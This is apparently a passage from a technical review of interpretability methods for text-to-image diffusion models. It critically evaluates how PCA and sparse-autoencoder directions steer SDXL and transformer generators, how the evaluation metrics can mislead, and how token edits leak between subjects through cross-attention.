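Suppose the true axes are size, (1, 0), and colour, (0, 1), and a search returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The four squared dot products are all 0.5, so the overlap is 2 and both precision and recall are 1, yet each recovered direction changes size and colour together. The shapes test therefore does not settle the rotation problem. ELROND found nearly all the changes the factors can produce, but we do not know whether any single component corresponds to one factor. Precision and recall also describe only the PCA subspace, so they do not show whether a sparse autoencoder would do better.

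An experiment on the same small model could settle whether each direction means one concept. A program could steer along one component at a time, measure the size, colour and position of the shape in each new picture, and record how many of these changed. That would test single directions against known factors, which is impossible on SDXL.

When Skierś and colleagues steered with the circle's two extra dimensions, the image changed 6 to 9 times as much as with random directions, so these dimensions are not just noise that the estimate mistook for structure. Yet they match none of the factors that generated the data. They come from the model's own gradients but have no concept behind them. Someone who saw such a strong change in a large model would probably look for a name for it, and might find one even if it matched no concept.

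One possible explanation is that the linear map produces vectors in only a small part of the 64-dimensional input space, so training never determines how the network should respond to the rest. The network still responds to vectors outside that part, and gradients reflect those responses. Token vectors in SDXL have 2,048 numbers, and adding a direction to one usually gives a vector that the encoder could not have produced from any text, so similar accidental responses may occur there too.

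### Random and discovered directions

Without known factors, the simplest check on a large model is whether the discovered directions change the picture more than random ones do. In an earlier version of the paper, Skierś and colleagues generated 2,000 pairs of pictures per concept, one picture before adding a direction and one after, and measured the DreamSim distance between the two. Depending on the concept, the average distance was 0.068 to 0.095 for random directions and 0.223 to 0.288, about three times as large, for discovered directions of the same length.

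A random direction should have some effect, since part of it falls inside the subspace that matters. PCA keeps 77 components for "cat". A random vector in 2,048 dimensions has, on average, 77/2,048 of its squared length in those components, so the part inside them is about a fifth as long as the whole vector. If the picture responded only to that part, and in proportion to it, discovered directions would have about five times the effect of random ones. The measured ratio for cats was 3.4. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that DreamSim distances need not grow in proportion to the edit, and they support the claim that the generator is sensitive mainly to changes in relatively few dimensions.

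These results do not support any claim about what the directions mean. The circle's surplus directions would pass this test easily, and so would an entangled direction that changed a cat's breed, pose and background at once. Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. Directions found for a different word, or the difference between two ordinary token vectors, would be a harder baseline because the network should respond to those as well.

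### What counts as the target attribute

A vision-language model also rated 300 pairs of pictures for each of the three methods. The success rates were 96.7% (290 pairs), 97.7% (293) and 94.0% (282). The top two differ by only three pairs, which is too few to show that either method is better.

The ratings concern a "target attribute", but it is unclear what that would be for a direction found without labels. Baumann and colleagues build their direction from prompts about age, so they have a target from the start, and an edit that makes a person taller has failed. An unlabelled direction has no target until someone looks at its effects and names one. If the name comes from the same pictures that the rater then judges, almost any change that can be seen and described will pass. An edit that ages a bear and turns it grey could count as a success for "older", for "greyer" or for "older and greyer".

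In a stricter test, one person or model would name the direction from pictures made with one set of seeds, and another would then check that name on new seeds and list everything else that changed. Schwettmann and colleagues did the first part for GANs, with a success rate of 66%. Their task was different, but their lower rate is a reason not to read 97% as the share of single-concept directions.

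The ratings also covered few of the features. Skierś and colleagues' sparse autoencoders have 8,395 active features in total for the five concepts they study most closely. Even if each of the 300 pairs had used a different feature, the ratings would have covered less than 4% of them.

### People comparing collages

In the user study, 40 volunteers compared pairs of picture collages of the same concept, one made with ELROND's PCA directions and the other with SDXL, SDXL-DMD or SliderSpace, the CLIP-based method of Gandikota and colleagues. For each pair, they chose which collage was more useful, which was more diverse and which was more creative. They did not see the methods' names, and the side ELROND appeared on was random. The study collected 764 comparisons, and 28 volunteers completed all 25 of theirs.

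Like SliderSpace's ratings, people's preferences between collages cannot show whether a single direction has one meaning. Participants were also told to focus on the main concept and try to ignore style, background and other details. That makes sense for comparing the variety of dogs, but many side effects would appear in those details.

Automatic measures of variety have the same limit. SDXL-DMD draws less varied pictures than SDXL, and Skierś and colleagues restore some of the variety by adding a mixture of three of their directions, chosen at random, to each picture. Recall, the share of a reference collection's variety that the new pictures cover, was 0.11 to 0.21 for plain SDXL-DMD, 0.48 to 0.61 with sparse autoencoder directions, and 0.49 to 0.72 with PCA directions. SliderSpace reached 0.39 to 0.58, and both kinds of ELROND direction beat it on every concept.

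Precision is the share of new pictures that resemble the reference collection. SliderSpace had higher precision than ELROND's sparse autoencoder directions on every concept except "monster". Of ELROND's two variants, the sparse autoencoder had the higher precision on four concepts and tied on "person". So ELROND is good at widening what a generator draws, its main purpose, but some of the added variety takes the pictures further from what SDXL would normally produce.

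### Ninety-five components or 1,880 features

PCA and sparse autoencoders give very different counts for the same gradients. On SDXL-DMD, PCA kept between 65 components (for "dog") and 95 (for "car"). The sparse autoencoders had between 1,425 active features (for "monster") and 1,880 (for "car"), out of 2,048.

The PCA count depends on the threshold for keeping a component. Skierś and colleagues keep a component if it explains more than 2.5/2,048 of the variance, which is 2.5 times the average component's share. This cutoff is sensible because pure noise would not normally pass it. If the gradients were noise spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the largest component in a sample of 10,000 would explain about 2.1 times the average share, by a standard result on random matrices.

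The number of dimensions does seem to reflect something about the concept. In the earlier version, Skierś and colleagues compared five general words with narrower ones, and the general word had more dimensions every time. For example, "dog" had 65 and "poodle" had 48, while "car" had 95 and "sedan" had 78. We would expect this if the dimensions measure how much variation a word allows. The count doesn't show whether dogs vary in 65 ways that people could name.

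The count of active features is easier to inflate, because a feature is active if it has ever fired on the data. The autoencoder also describes each gradient with 32 features at once, and when the features far outnumber the dimensions, many different sets of 32 may describe a gradient almost equally well. By the spark condition, if the useful variation for "dog" really had 65 dimensions, a unique sparse description would require k to be at most 32, which is the value used, and the dictionary to be as well spread out as possible. The 1,601 active dog features therefore cannot be read as a list of 1,601 attributes. Many may be finer versions or combinations of others, as Leask and colleagues found in language models.

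### Do the paths through CLIP's space really curve?

Skierś and colleagues inferred a mismatch between CLIP's geometry and the generator's from an experiment on 700 pairs of concepts. For each pair, they moved in a straight line between the two text vectors, generated pictures along the way and tracked the pictures' positions in CLIP's image space. If the path in that space were straight, consecutive steps would point the same way and have a cosine similarity of 1. The average was −0.47, which they take to show that the path is highly non-linear.

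A value below zero need not mean that a path keeps doubling back, because unrelated points give almost the same value. For three unrelated points p₁, p₂ and p₃, the steps p₂ − p₁ and p₃ − p₂ both contain p₂, with opposite signs. If s is the average squared distance of a point from the centre, the expected dot product of the steps is −s and the expected squared length of each is 2s, so their cosine similarity is about −s/(2s) = −0.5. *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry* (2026), a study of movement sequences, derives this value and uses it instead of 0 as the baseline for an unstructured path.

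A perfectly straight path can also give −0.47 if the pictures scatter around it. Let each step along the line have length δ, and let s now be the average squared distance of a picture from its place on the line. The cosine similarity is then roughly

(δ² − s) / (δ² + 2s)

which equals −0.47 when s is about 25 times δ². In other words, the pictures would scatter about five times as far as the path advances at each step. Short steps make this quite possible. The other measures have the same problem. The distance between the ends of the path was only 17% of its total length, but scatter lengthens any path by making it zigzag.

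The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a curved path from a straight one with a lot of scatter. Averaging the CLIP vectors of many seeds at each point would cancel most of the scatter and show the path's shape. ELROND's better recall is stronger evidence that SliderSpace misses some of the generator's variety, but it doesn't show that CLIP's geometry is the reason.

### Failures without a rate

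Skierś and colleagues show examples of inert and artefact directions on SDXL-DMD. Both PCA and the sparse autoencoder can produce directions that people cannot interpret.

Artefacts are unsurprising in a method built on gradients, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while steering moves the token vector a long way along the same line. Baumann and colleagues found that their pictures usually changed gradually, but for large edits most of the change sometimes happened within a short stretch of the path. A direction that changes only fur colour at first may have a quite different effect at full strength.

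Skierś and colleagues steer a monster and a car in the same picture, each through its own token in the prompt. They don't steer during the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, because the layout forms early. In these examples each subject changes separately, and they describe the interference as limited. In other examples, steering one subject at high strength also changes the other. Baumann and colleagues report a related weakness in their method. The generator sometimes gives one subject's attributes to another, and their method inherits this problem.

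Skierś and colleagues don't report how often inert directions, artefacts or interference occur. The examples show only that all three do. Their frequencies can't be worked out from the vision-language ratings, because the overall failure rate of 2% to 6% doesn't separate inert edits from artefacts or measure what happens to a second subject.

Counting these failures would not be especially hard. PCA gives 379 components for the five concepts, few enough for people to grade every one. For the sparse autoencoders, a random sample of 200 features would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 10% to within about four percentage points. Interference is a little harder to measure because its rate depends on steering strength. A weak edit to "monster" may leave the car unchanged only because it hardly changes the monster either, so the study should measure how much the car changes for a given change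 in the monster.

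## Sparse autoencoder features tested by intervention

A feature can be easy to name from the pictures that activate it and still do nothing when someone steers with it. This is possible because one vector, its encoder row w, determines when the feature is active, while another, its decoder column d, is the direction that steering adds. Suppose the rest of the generator turns an inner vector x into a picture f(x), and let J = ∂f/∂x. For a feature that is among the top k,

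activation = w·(x − b), change in the picture ≈ λJd

The activation doesn't depend on J, and the change in the picture doesn't depend on w. A feature could be active on every tent and nothing else, yet have Jd close to zero, so that adding d barely changes the picture. Training doesn't rule this out, because the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure the effect on the picture. The autoencoders that Skierś and colleagues trained on gradients are a partial exception, since gradients leave out changes that have no effect.

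Researchers test features by changing them during generation. Adding a feature shows whether it is enough to produce the concept, and removing it shows whether the picture depends on it. The two tests can give different results. A feature for jacket buttons may produce nothing in a picture without a jacket, and removing it may change little if other features also represent buttons.

### Features that people can read but not use

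Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders inside SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks that use the prompt through cross-attention, and the team picked the four that mattered most when they switched blocks off one at a time. Each of the four adds an update vector at every location in a 16 × 16 grid over the image. The team trained on 384 million of these vectors per block, from 1.5 million prompts, and the best dictionaries had 5,120 entries with k = 160.

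The directions here belong to places in the image and not to words in the prompt, unlike those of SAEdit, a method that edits token vectors. To steer, Surkov and colleagues replace the update u at location (i, j) with

u′ᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼd

where A is a map of steering strengths. Someone can therefore paint tiger stripes onto a pirate's face and set A to zero everywhere else.

The team examined the nine most active features in each block for a prompt about a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, using an early set of dictionaries with k = 10. In a block that mostly adds local details, nearly all nine features had a clear meaning, but only six had the expected effect when the team strengthened or weakened them. The other three included a feature for pavilions and one for the right-hand part of the image. In the bottleneck block, eight of the nine features responded to something recognisable,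 such as necks or the left side of faces, but most interventions barely changed the picture.

Checking more pictures also corrected the names of some features. One feature was active on the sloth's suit, but the other pictures in which it was active, and the picture it produced from an empty prompt, suggested that it represented costumed characters at a festive scene. Another feature, which had seemed to represent strings of lights, covered party decorations in general.

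A feature can also look inert because of how someone adds it. Ordinary SDXL runs its network twice per denoising step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε = ε_∅ + s(ε_y − ε_∅)

This is called classifier-free guidance, and s is usually well above 1. If a feature shifts both predictions by δ, the result shifts by δ. Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt shifts the result by sδ, and also subtracting it from the run without the prompt shifts the result by (2s − 1)δ. With s = 5, the three shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. When Surkov and colleagues added their tiger-stripe feature to both runs, it had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked in the other two cases.

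The effect of an intervention also depends on its timing. In SDXL with 25 denoising steps, interventions that started later left more of the original picture intact, and features from a block that controls colour and texture started working later than features from a block that controls composition. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) study the same process in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use object detection and segmentation to link features to objects, then intervene on composition and style at different stages of denoising. The link to an object shows only what a feature responds to, so the interventions are needed to test what it produces.

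### Moving many features at once

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, which covers nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs of prompts. Each pair differs in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with a bunny. The program generates both pictures from the same noise and uses a segmentation network to mark the animal in each. It then ranks every feature by

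(feature's share of all activation in the pig) − (feature's share of all activation in the bunny)

and regenerates the bunny with the top pig features added and the top bunny features subtracted. A good transfer brings the picture closer to the pig prompt by CLIP's measure, while the LPIPS distance from the original bunny stays small.

For eight of the nine kinds of edit, autoencoder features gave a better trade-off than single neurons or a simpler method that transfers the whole update vector. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture instead. The simpler method was also highly effective, and the more features the program moved, the closer its results came to that method's. This is expected because all the active features add up to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the whole vector. RIEBench therefore shows that groups of features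 carry visual content from one picture to another, but gives little evidence about whether any single feature stands for one concept.

The benchmark also counts how often each block supplies the chosen features. Because the ranking uses activations, this count measures where activity differs between the two pictures, not where a change has the most effect. Surkov and colleagues take a low count for the bottleneck as a sign of weak influence, but the ranking seldom chose features from the composition block either, and that block had a strong influence when the team edited pictures by hand.

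### Good reconstruction with few usable features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two newer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which use transformers instead of a U-Net. For each generator, they combined five layers with three kinds of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the input. Every autoencoder had a dictionary of 18,432 entries. They trained each combination only once, so another run may produce different features, as happens in language models.

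The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy. They also counted how many entries were in use near the end of training. In a sample of 184 entries, they counted how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures. People have too little evidence to name an entry that is active in only a few pictures.

The most extreme case was a top-k autoencoder on an early layer of Nitro. It explained 99.97% of the variance using about 280 of its entries (1.5%), and only one of the 184 sampled entries was active in enough pictures. Xu and colleagues point out that *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) had found the same combination of high explained variance and many inactive entries in FLUX.

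Choosing a layer by its reconstruction quality can lead to the wrong one. In all 30 comparisons between the earliest and latest layers tested, the latest layer had worse reconstruction but more entries in use. For one top-k design on SANA-Sprint, explained variance fell from 0.996 at the earliest layer to 0.854 at the latest, while the share of sampled entries with enough pictures rose from 18.5% to 99.5%. In every matched comparison, subtracting the average input vector at the start of training also brought more entries into use.

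### One thousand edits with one feature each

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a single feature could make a requested change. Their benchmark has 100 targets, such as a red dress, a wooden table or an open umbrella, each in ten scenes. To find a feature for each target, they use SigLIP 2, an encoder that, like CLIP, places pictures and text in a shared space. For each feature, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and average their SigLIP vectors. For the red dress, they then pick the feature whose average best matches the words "red dress". Since this can return a feature for dresses of any colour, a second method, contrastive retrieval, first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress".

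The program adds the chosen direction inside the outline of the dress at every denoising step. It tries ten strengths and keeps the one that most increases the SigLIP match between that region and the target words. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also generate a picture from a prompt that names the target. They average each picture's internal vectors in that region and use the difference between the two averages as a dense direction.

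Contrastive retrieval with the best dictionary for each generator achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro, and 86% on the slower SANA model from which SANA-Sprint derives. The averages over all 15 dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%. These are strong results for single features, but they are ratios of average gains, and the feature was chosen separately for each request and its strength separately for each picture. They don't mean that a typical feature works 86% as well as the dense direction.

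Choosing the best of ten strengths also inflates the gains. Even a useless feature changes the score a little, sometimes upwards, and the best of ten independent tries would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The dense direction's gain is inflated in the same way, which pulls the ratio towards 100%. For example, if the true gains were 20 and 30 and the selection added 5 to each, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%. The test also uses SigLIP for retrieval, for choosing the strength and for scoring the result, so it is circular in the same way as SliderSpace's CLIP scores.

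The benchmark has no baseline that steers with randomly chosen features, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from selection. It does compare two retrieval methods that each get ten tries. Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain with all 15 dictionaries on all three generators, so the choice of feature matters.

The scores for the surroundings are less encouraging. On SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary had a smaller gain than the dense direction (0.033 against 0.039) and changed the rest of the picture more (an LPIPS distance of 0.166 against 0.147). On Nitro, the dictionary with the highest gain changed the surroundings slightly less than the dense direction did. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the gain in the dress but nearly doubled the change outside it. Colours and textures were easier to change than states and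 shapes, such as an open umbrella.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the edit damages the surroundings because the program selects a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what the feature's decoder column adds. Choosing features by their effects might help. They cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that this improved steering in language models.

Two smaller experiments show the same gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. In the first, one feature's activation was used to detect nudity. Given one picture with nudity and one without, from a held-out set of 118, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time. In the second, Xu and colleagues reversed one feature for each of ten art styles. A classifier no longer detected the target style in 54% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44% on Nitro. When they reversed a feature chosen for another style, those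 figures were only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect depended on which feature was reversed. Success also varied greatly by style. On SANA-Sprint, the method suppressed mosaics strongly and neon lines hardly at all, and on Nitro it was the other way round.

### Twenty objects, removed and inserted

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, starts with a named object, looks for the set of features that represents it, and tests whether that same set can be used both to remove the object and to insert it. The studies above instead examined what a given feature means or which single feature best matches a phrase. Baker compares five methods on 20 objects, from bears to waterfalls, using the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo.

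Baker's own method, ESSI, uses segmentation to mark which image locations show the object. It ranks features by how much larger their share of activation is on that object than on other objects. It then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features that lets a simple classifier tell the object from its background at least 95% as accurately as with all 5,120. Adaptive thresholding starts with 64 features and repeatedly discards the least useful. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of up to eight features. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja (2025), ranks features over whole pictures, then chooses how many to use and the removal strength by scoring generated pictures. CASL, by He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), trains a separate map for each concept and uses one feature.

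To test removal, Baker generated each object in 50 styles and counted how often a classifier no longer recognised it. To test insertion, Baker added an object's features inside the outline of a different object, then divided the change in the classifier's score for the inserted object by the average change for the other 19. A ratio of 1 means that the inserted object's score changed only as much as the others' did on average. The table gives results for the removal strengths that worked best in a search, and the insertion tests used the same strengths.

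| Method | Most features allowed | Target object removed | Other objects still recognised | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 64 | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 64 | 69.4% | 99.6% | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 8 | 61.5% | 99.3% | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 30 | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 |
| CASL | 1 | 19.1% | 81.2% | 0.51 |

SAeUron was best at removal and ESSI at insertion. ESSI's main advantage is that it finds its features with about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron. That figure excludes the search for the best strength, which ESSI's scores in the table depend on. With the search included, ESSI uses only about eight times less computation.

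This test removes an object by reversing a feature, which is a larger change than deleting it. The edit replaces the feature's activation zᵢ with γμᵢzᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's average activation on pictures of the object. Setting γ to 0 would delete the feature, but the search tried only values from −1 to −30, which push the vector in the opposite direction. With zᵢ = 2, μᵢ = 0.5 and γ = −10, for example, the activation goes from 2 to −10, a change six times as large as deletion. A success therefore shows that the reversed direction suppresses the object, but not that the picture depended on the feature. The test also checks what survives only in pictures of other objects, so it would miss any damage to the rest of a bear picture when the bear is removed.

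The insertion ratio uses absolute changes, so an edit that made a picture look less like a cat would score as well as one that made it look more like a cat by the same amount. A ratio of 2.64 therefore shows that the edit affects the intended object more than others, but it doesn't show that the object appears.

Some objects passed the removal test but failed the insertion test. With ESSI's features, frogs disappeared from every picture while the other objects stayed recognisable. Adding the same features to pictures of other objects gave a ratio of 1.00, meaning the frog score changed no more than the scores for other objects. Rabbits were almost as easy to remove, and their insertion ratio was 0.91. For waterfalls, removal was perfect and the insertion ratio was 2.70. If only removal had been tested, all three sets of features would have scored about the same.

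Baker also tried using a classifier on the block's inner vectors to choose the edit's strength without generating pictures. The method looks for the weakest edit that leaves the classifier detecting the object in at most 5% of the locations where it did before. At the strength chosen this way, ESSI removed the object from only 67.6% of the pictures. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore what the edit removed.

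### How many features one concept needs

Baker's appendix gives the limits in the table but not the number of features each method chose, so it does not directly show whether one object needs one feature. But for frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, ESSI, adaptive thresholding, optimal sparse probing and SAeUron have identical insertion scores to three decimals at all three strength settings. The simplest explanation is that all four chose the same features. If so, each of these objects has one, two or five features, because optimal sparse probing allows at most eight and SAeUron tried only sets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more. For most of the other objects the methods' scores differed, which suggests that several different sets can represent the same object about equally well, or that none represents it fully.

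Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) count features per concept directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on the output of CLIP and DINOv2, which do not generate images. One data set contains bird photographs that people labelled with 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or brown upperparts. The other contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object.

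They treat each feature as simply on or off in a picture and compare it with the labels. If P is the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute, and R the share of the attribute's pictures in which the feature is on, the match is

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose ten pictures show a striped breast, and a feature is on in five of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F₁ score is 0.67. If a second feature is on in four of the other five and nowhere else, the pair has a recall of 0.9 and an F₁ score of 0.95. The method adds features one at a time until the match stops improving.

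Sets of up to three features generally matched the labels better than the single best feature. When the team allowed up to 20, half of the bird attributes ended with five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. One feature could also help to match several attributes. For example, a feature for yellow could help to match a yellow head, crown and throat. The method counts a concept as present if any feature in the set is on. This works when a concept's examples are spread over several features, but not when the concept needs two features at once, such as one for stripes and one for the breast, because either alone would count as a match. The number of features per attribute therefore reflects only the first kind of sharing.

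A feature might also match a concept because it responds to things that often appear with it. One feature that matched "sports ball" was active on tennis scenes in general, including one without a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ in whether one kind of object is present. For birds, they calculate a score by taking the average change in whether the added attribute's features are on and subtracting the same change for the removed attribute's features. Features that respond correctly score above zero.

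Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but scored worse on the edited pairs. With CLIP and top-k autoencoders on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 entries, while the score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Most designs also scored worse at large sizes on everyday scenes. With DINOv2, the decline was usually milder, and the score on birds kept rising with size for one design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but they tested only 128 to 4,096 entries, and the dictionaries used by Surkov and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues are larger.

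These edits change the input picture and measure the feature, which is the reverse of steering. They test what a feature responds to much better than example pictures do, but they cannot show what its direction would produce in a generator. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the two are only loosely related. After they excluded the three weakest dictionaries for each generator, dictionaries with more searchable features tended to give better steering on the SANA models but worse steering on Nitro.

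### Supervised alternatives

Training with names avoids the search for a matching feature. CASL starts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder but learns a new map from its activations z to an edit of the generator's inner vector, Δh = Wz + c. As Baker describes it, training rewards edits that move the picture in CLIP's space the way the text moves from "a photo" to, for example, "a photo of a cat". CASL then keeps only the feature j with the largest column in W and steers with

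h′ = h + αWⱼzⱼ

CASL learns Wⱼ in this second round of training rather than taking it from the feature's decoder column. Even when CASL works, then, it shows only that the feature's activation is a useful trigger for a learned edit, not that the unsupervised direction stands for the concept.

In Baker's comparison, CASL did poorly on every measure. Baker attributes this to the different experimental setup. He et al. developed CASL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps and tested it on facial attributes, whereas Baker used SDXL Turbo with one step and 20 very different objects. He et al. also did not specify the optimizer, learning rate or number of training steps. Baker tried many settings, including more denoising steps, and none worked well.

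Another likely reason is that the formula makes the edit proportional to zⱼ, so the edit does nothing wherever the feature is inactive. A feature that responds only to cats is inactive in a picture of a bear, so no value of α can insert a cat there. CASL's insertion ratio was zero for 13 of the 20 objects. This may matter less on faces, because a feature for smiling might already be weakly active on any mouth. For other objects, the edit changed too much. Removing statues with CASL changed the overall statistics of the pictures by an FID of 268, compared with 12 for SAeUron.

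A supervised autoencoder ties some of its entries to named concepts during training. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, by Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), takes a related approach, making part of the generator express its inner vector through labelled concepts. Surkov and colleagues point out that this requires labelled data, which their own method does not. A concept missing from the labels also gets no entry. Even a labelled direction can change more than one concept, as Haas and colleagues found when their glasses direction also raised the age score.

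Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the raw CLIP vectors. On both data sets, these classifiers matched the labels far better than any set of up to three autoencoder features did. The vectors therefore contained much of the information about these attributes, but the autoencoders, which were trained without labels, had not isolated it in one feature or a few.

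## How one token's vector comes to affect another word's picture

In "a bear and a bird", editing the vector for "bear" can affect the bird's part of the picture through several routes. The architecture shows which routes exist, but measuring how much each one contributes requires experiments.

### Editing before or after the text encoder

You can add a direction to the lookup-table vector for "bear" before the text encoder processes it. The encoder then recomputes the vector of every token that can receive information from "bear". In both CLIP and T5, these tokens include "bird", so its vector changes before the image network runs.

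The other place to make the edit is the encoder's output. The program replaces e(j), the contextual embedding of "bear", with e(j) + λd and leaves the other text vectors unchanged. Skierś and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both edit here. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) does the same with a single T5 vector in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. With an edit at this point, the image network receives the same vector for "bird" as it would without the edit, so any change to the bird has to arise inside the image network.

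### What the edit changes in cross-attention

Let a(p,i) be the weight that image location p gives to token i, and let W be the matrix that turns token vectors into values. The cross-attention output at p is

o(p) = Σᵢ a(p,i) W e(i)

Adding λd to e(j) changes this output by

Δo(p) = a(p,j) λWd + Σᵢ [a′(p,i) − a(p,i)] W e′(i)

where a′ and e′ are the weights and vectors after the edit. The first part is the direct term. It gives the change if every location kept its old weights and simply received a different vector for "bear". The second part appears because the edit also changes the key for "bear", and the softmax then redistributes the weights.

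Only one matching score changes at this step, because the query and all the other keys stay the same. With W_K as the matrix that produces keys and q(p) as the query, the score for "bear" changes by λκ, where

κ = q(p)·(W_K d)/√m

and its new weight is

a′(p,j) = a(p,j)e^{λκ} / [1 − a(p,j) + a(p,j)e^{λκ}]

The weights of all the other tokens shrink or grow by the same factor, so the total stays at one. If κ is positive at a spot on the bird, that spot takes more from "bear" and less from "bird".

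These formulas follow from the definition of attention, without any experiment. They are exact for one attention head in the first layer that uses the edited vector. In later layers the queries also change, because the edit has already changed the picture.

The direct term is zero only where a(p,j) is zero, and softmax weights are always positive. Its size depends partly on the words. *MIFO* (2025) points out that tokens with related meanings have similar keys, so a location that matches one tends to match the other too. Its plots of attention weights show that related tokens get higher weights in both subjects' regions. A bear and a dog should therefore interfere more than a bear and a waterfall.

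### Why a leak can appear only at high strength

Suppose the direction for age also makes things grey, and consider only the greyness. Let Wd add 0.1 units of grey per unit of strength, and let the original text vectors add none. At a spot on the bear, "bear" has a weight of 0.60. At a spot on the bird, "bear" has a weight of 0.02 and "bird" has 0.68. At both spots κ is 0.1, and people notice a change of 0.1 units or more. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formulas.

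| Strength λ | Grey added to the bear | Weight of "bear" at the bird | Grey added to the bird, direct term only | Grey added to the bird, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 3.95 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.11 |

At a strength of 5, people would see a greyer bear and an unchanged bird. At 40, the bird gains more than half as much grey as the bear. The direct term alone would stay below the visible threshold at both strengths, because it grows only in proportion to the strength. Most of the leak comes from the softmax. The weight of "bear" at the bird grows almost exponentially with strength while it is small, but its weight at the bear is already large and cannot exceed one. The weight of "bird" at the bird also falls from 0.68 to 0.33, so the bird may lose its shape as well as its colour.

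A negative κ causes a different problem. With κ = −0.1 and a strength of 40, "bear" contributes almost nothing to the bird, but its weight at the bear drops from 0.60 to 0.03. If "bird" started with a weight of 0.10 there, that weight would rise to 0.24, which might make the bear more birdlike.

The failures that Skierś and colleagues show fit this pattern, since a second subject changes when the strength is high. But a few examples are not enough to tell which part of the formula is responsible. They also raised the strength from 1 to 100 for "monster", and the variety of the pictures rose smoothly while their match with the prompt fell smoothly. This is compatible with the formula, which is also smooth, but a prompt with one subject can't show whether a second subject would change faster than the first.

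### Context already in the edited vector

When a location gives more weight to a token, it receives more of everything in that token's vector, including any context from other words. In CLIP, the vector for "bird" may contain some information about the bear. An edit that raises the weight of "bird" would then bring in more of that information along with the intended change.

The amount of context in a token's vector varies. Kaplan and colleagues found information from another item in about 11% of the pairs they tested with T5. *Magnet* (2024) compared CLIP's vectors for 60 objects with and without one of seven colour words in front, and found that the effect of the colour differed from object to object.

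*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes a method that removes a concept from a generator by adding a matrix ΔW to its weights. The matrix is chosen so that ΔWv = 0 for the vector v of each concept the method should preserve. Because of the same mixing, the encoder produces v + c in a real prompt, where c comes from the surrounding words, so the edit changes the generator's response by ΔWc. The paper gives this as one explanation for small but consistent changes to the concepts that the method was supposed to preserve.

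Context can also determine what a single vector controls. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image networks to draw two shapes in a stated arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. In one version, every token had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position, so no vector contained any context. The network learned to take the arrangement and the shapes from separate tokens, using a different attention head for each. With T5, it took both from a single token whose vector combined them. Both versions learned the task almost perfectly, but the T5 version's accuracy collapsed when the researchers added one filler word to the prompt. Editing the combined vector could plausibly move a shape as well as alter it, although the experiment didn't test this.

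### Summary tokens and the pooled prompt vector

An edit made before the encoder also changes the summary tokens, which can pass it on to any part of the picture. An edit to the encoder's output for "bear" leaves the summary tokens unchanged, so they still encode the original bear and can weaken the edit. If "bear" loses weight at some location, part of that weight goes to the summary tokens. Because they carry information about the whole prompt, that location may also receive more of the other subject. With cross-attention, however, the summary tokens can't carry an edit made to the output for "bear".

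Some generators also use a pooled prompt vector, which is a single vector for the whole text, usually CLIP's output at the end marker. It doesn't pass through attention. A small network combines it with the current denoising step t to produce a vector y, and y then rescales and shifts the vectors s inside the image network:

y = MLP(t, CLIP(prompt)), Mod(s) = α(y)·s + β(y)

The factors α and β are the same at every location, so a change to the pooled vector can't be limited to the bear's part of the picture. An edit before CLIP changes this vector, but an edit to one output token changes it only if the program recomputes the pooled vector from the edited output.

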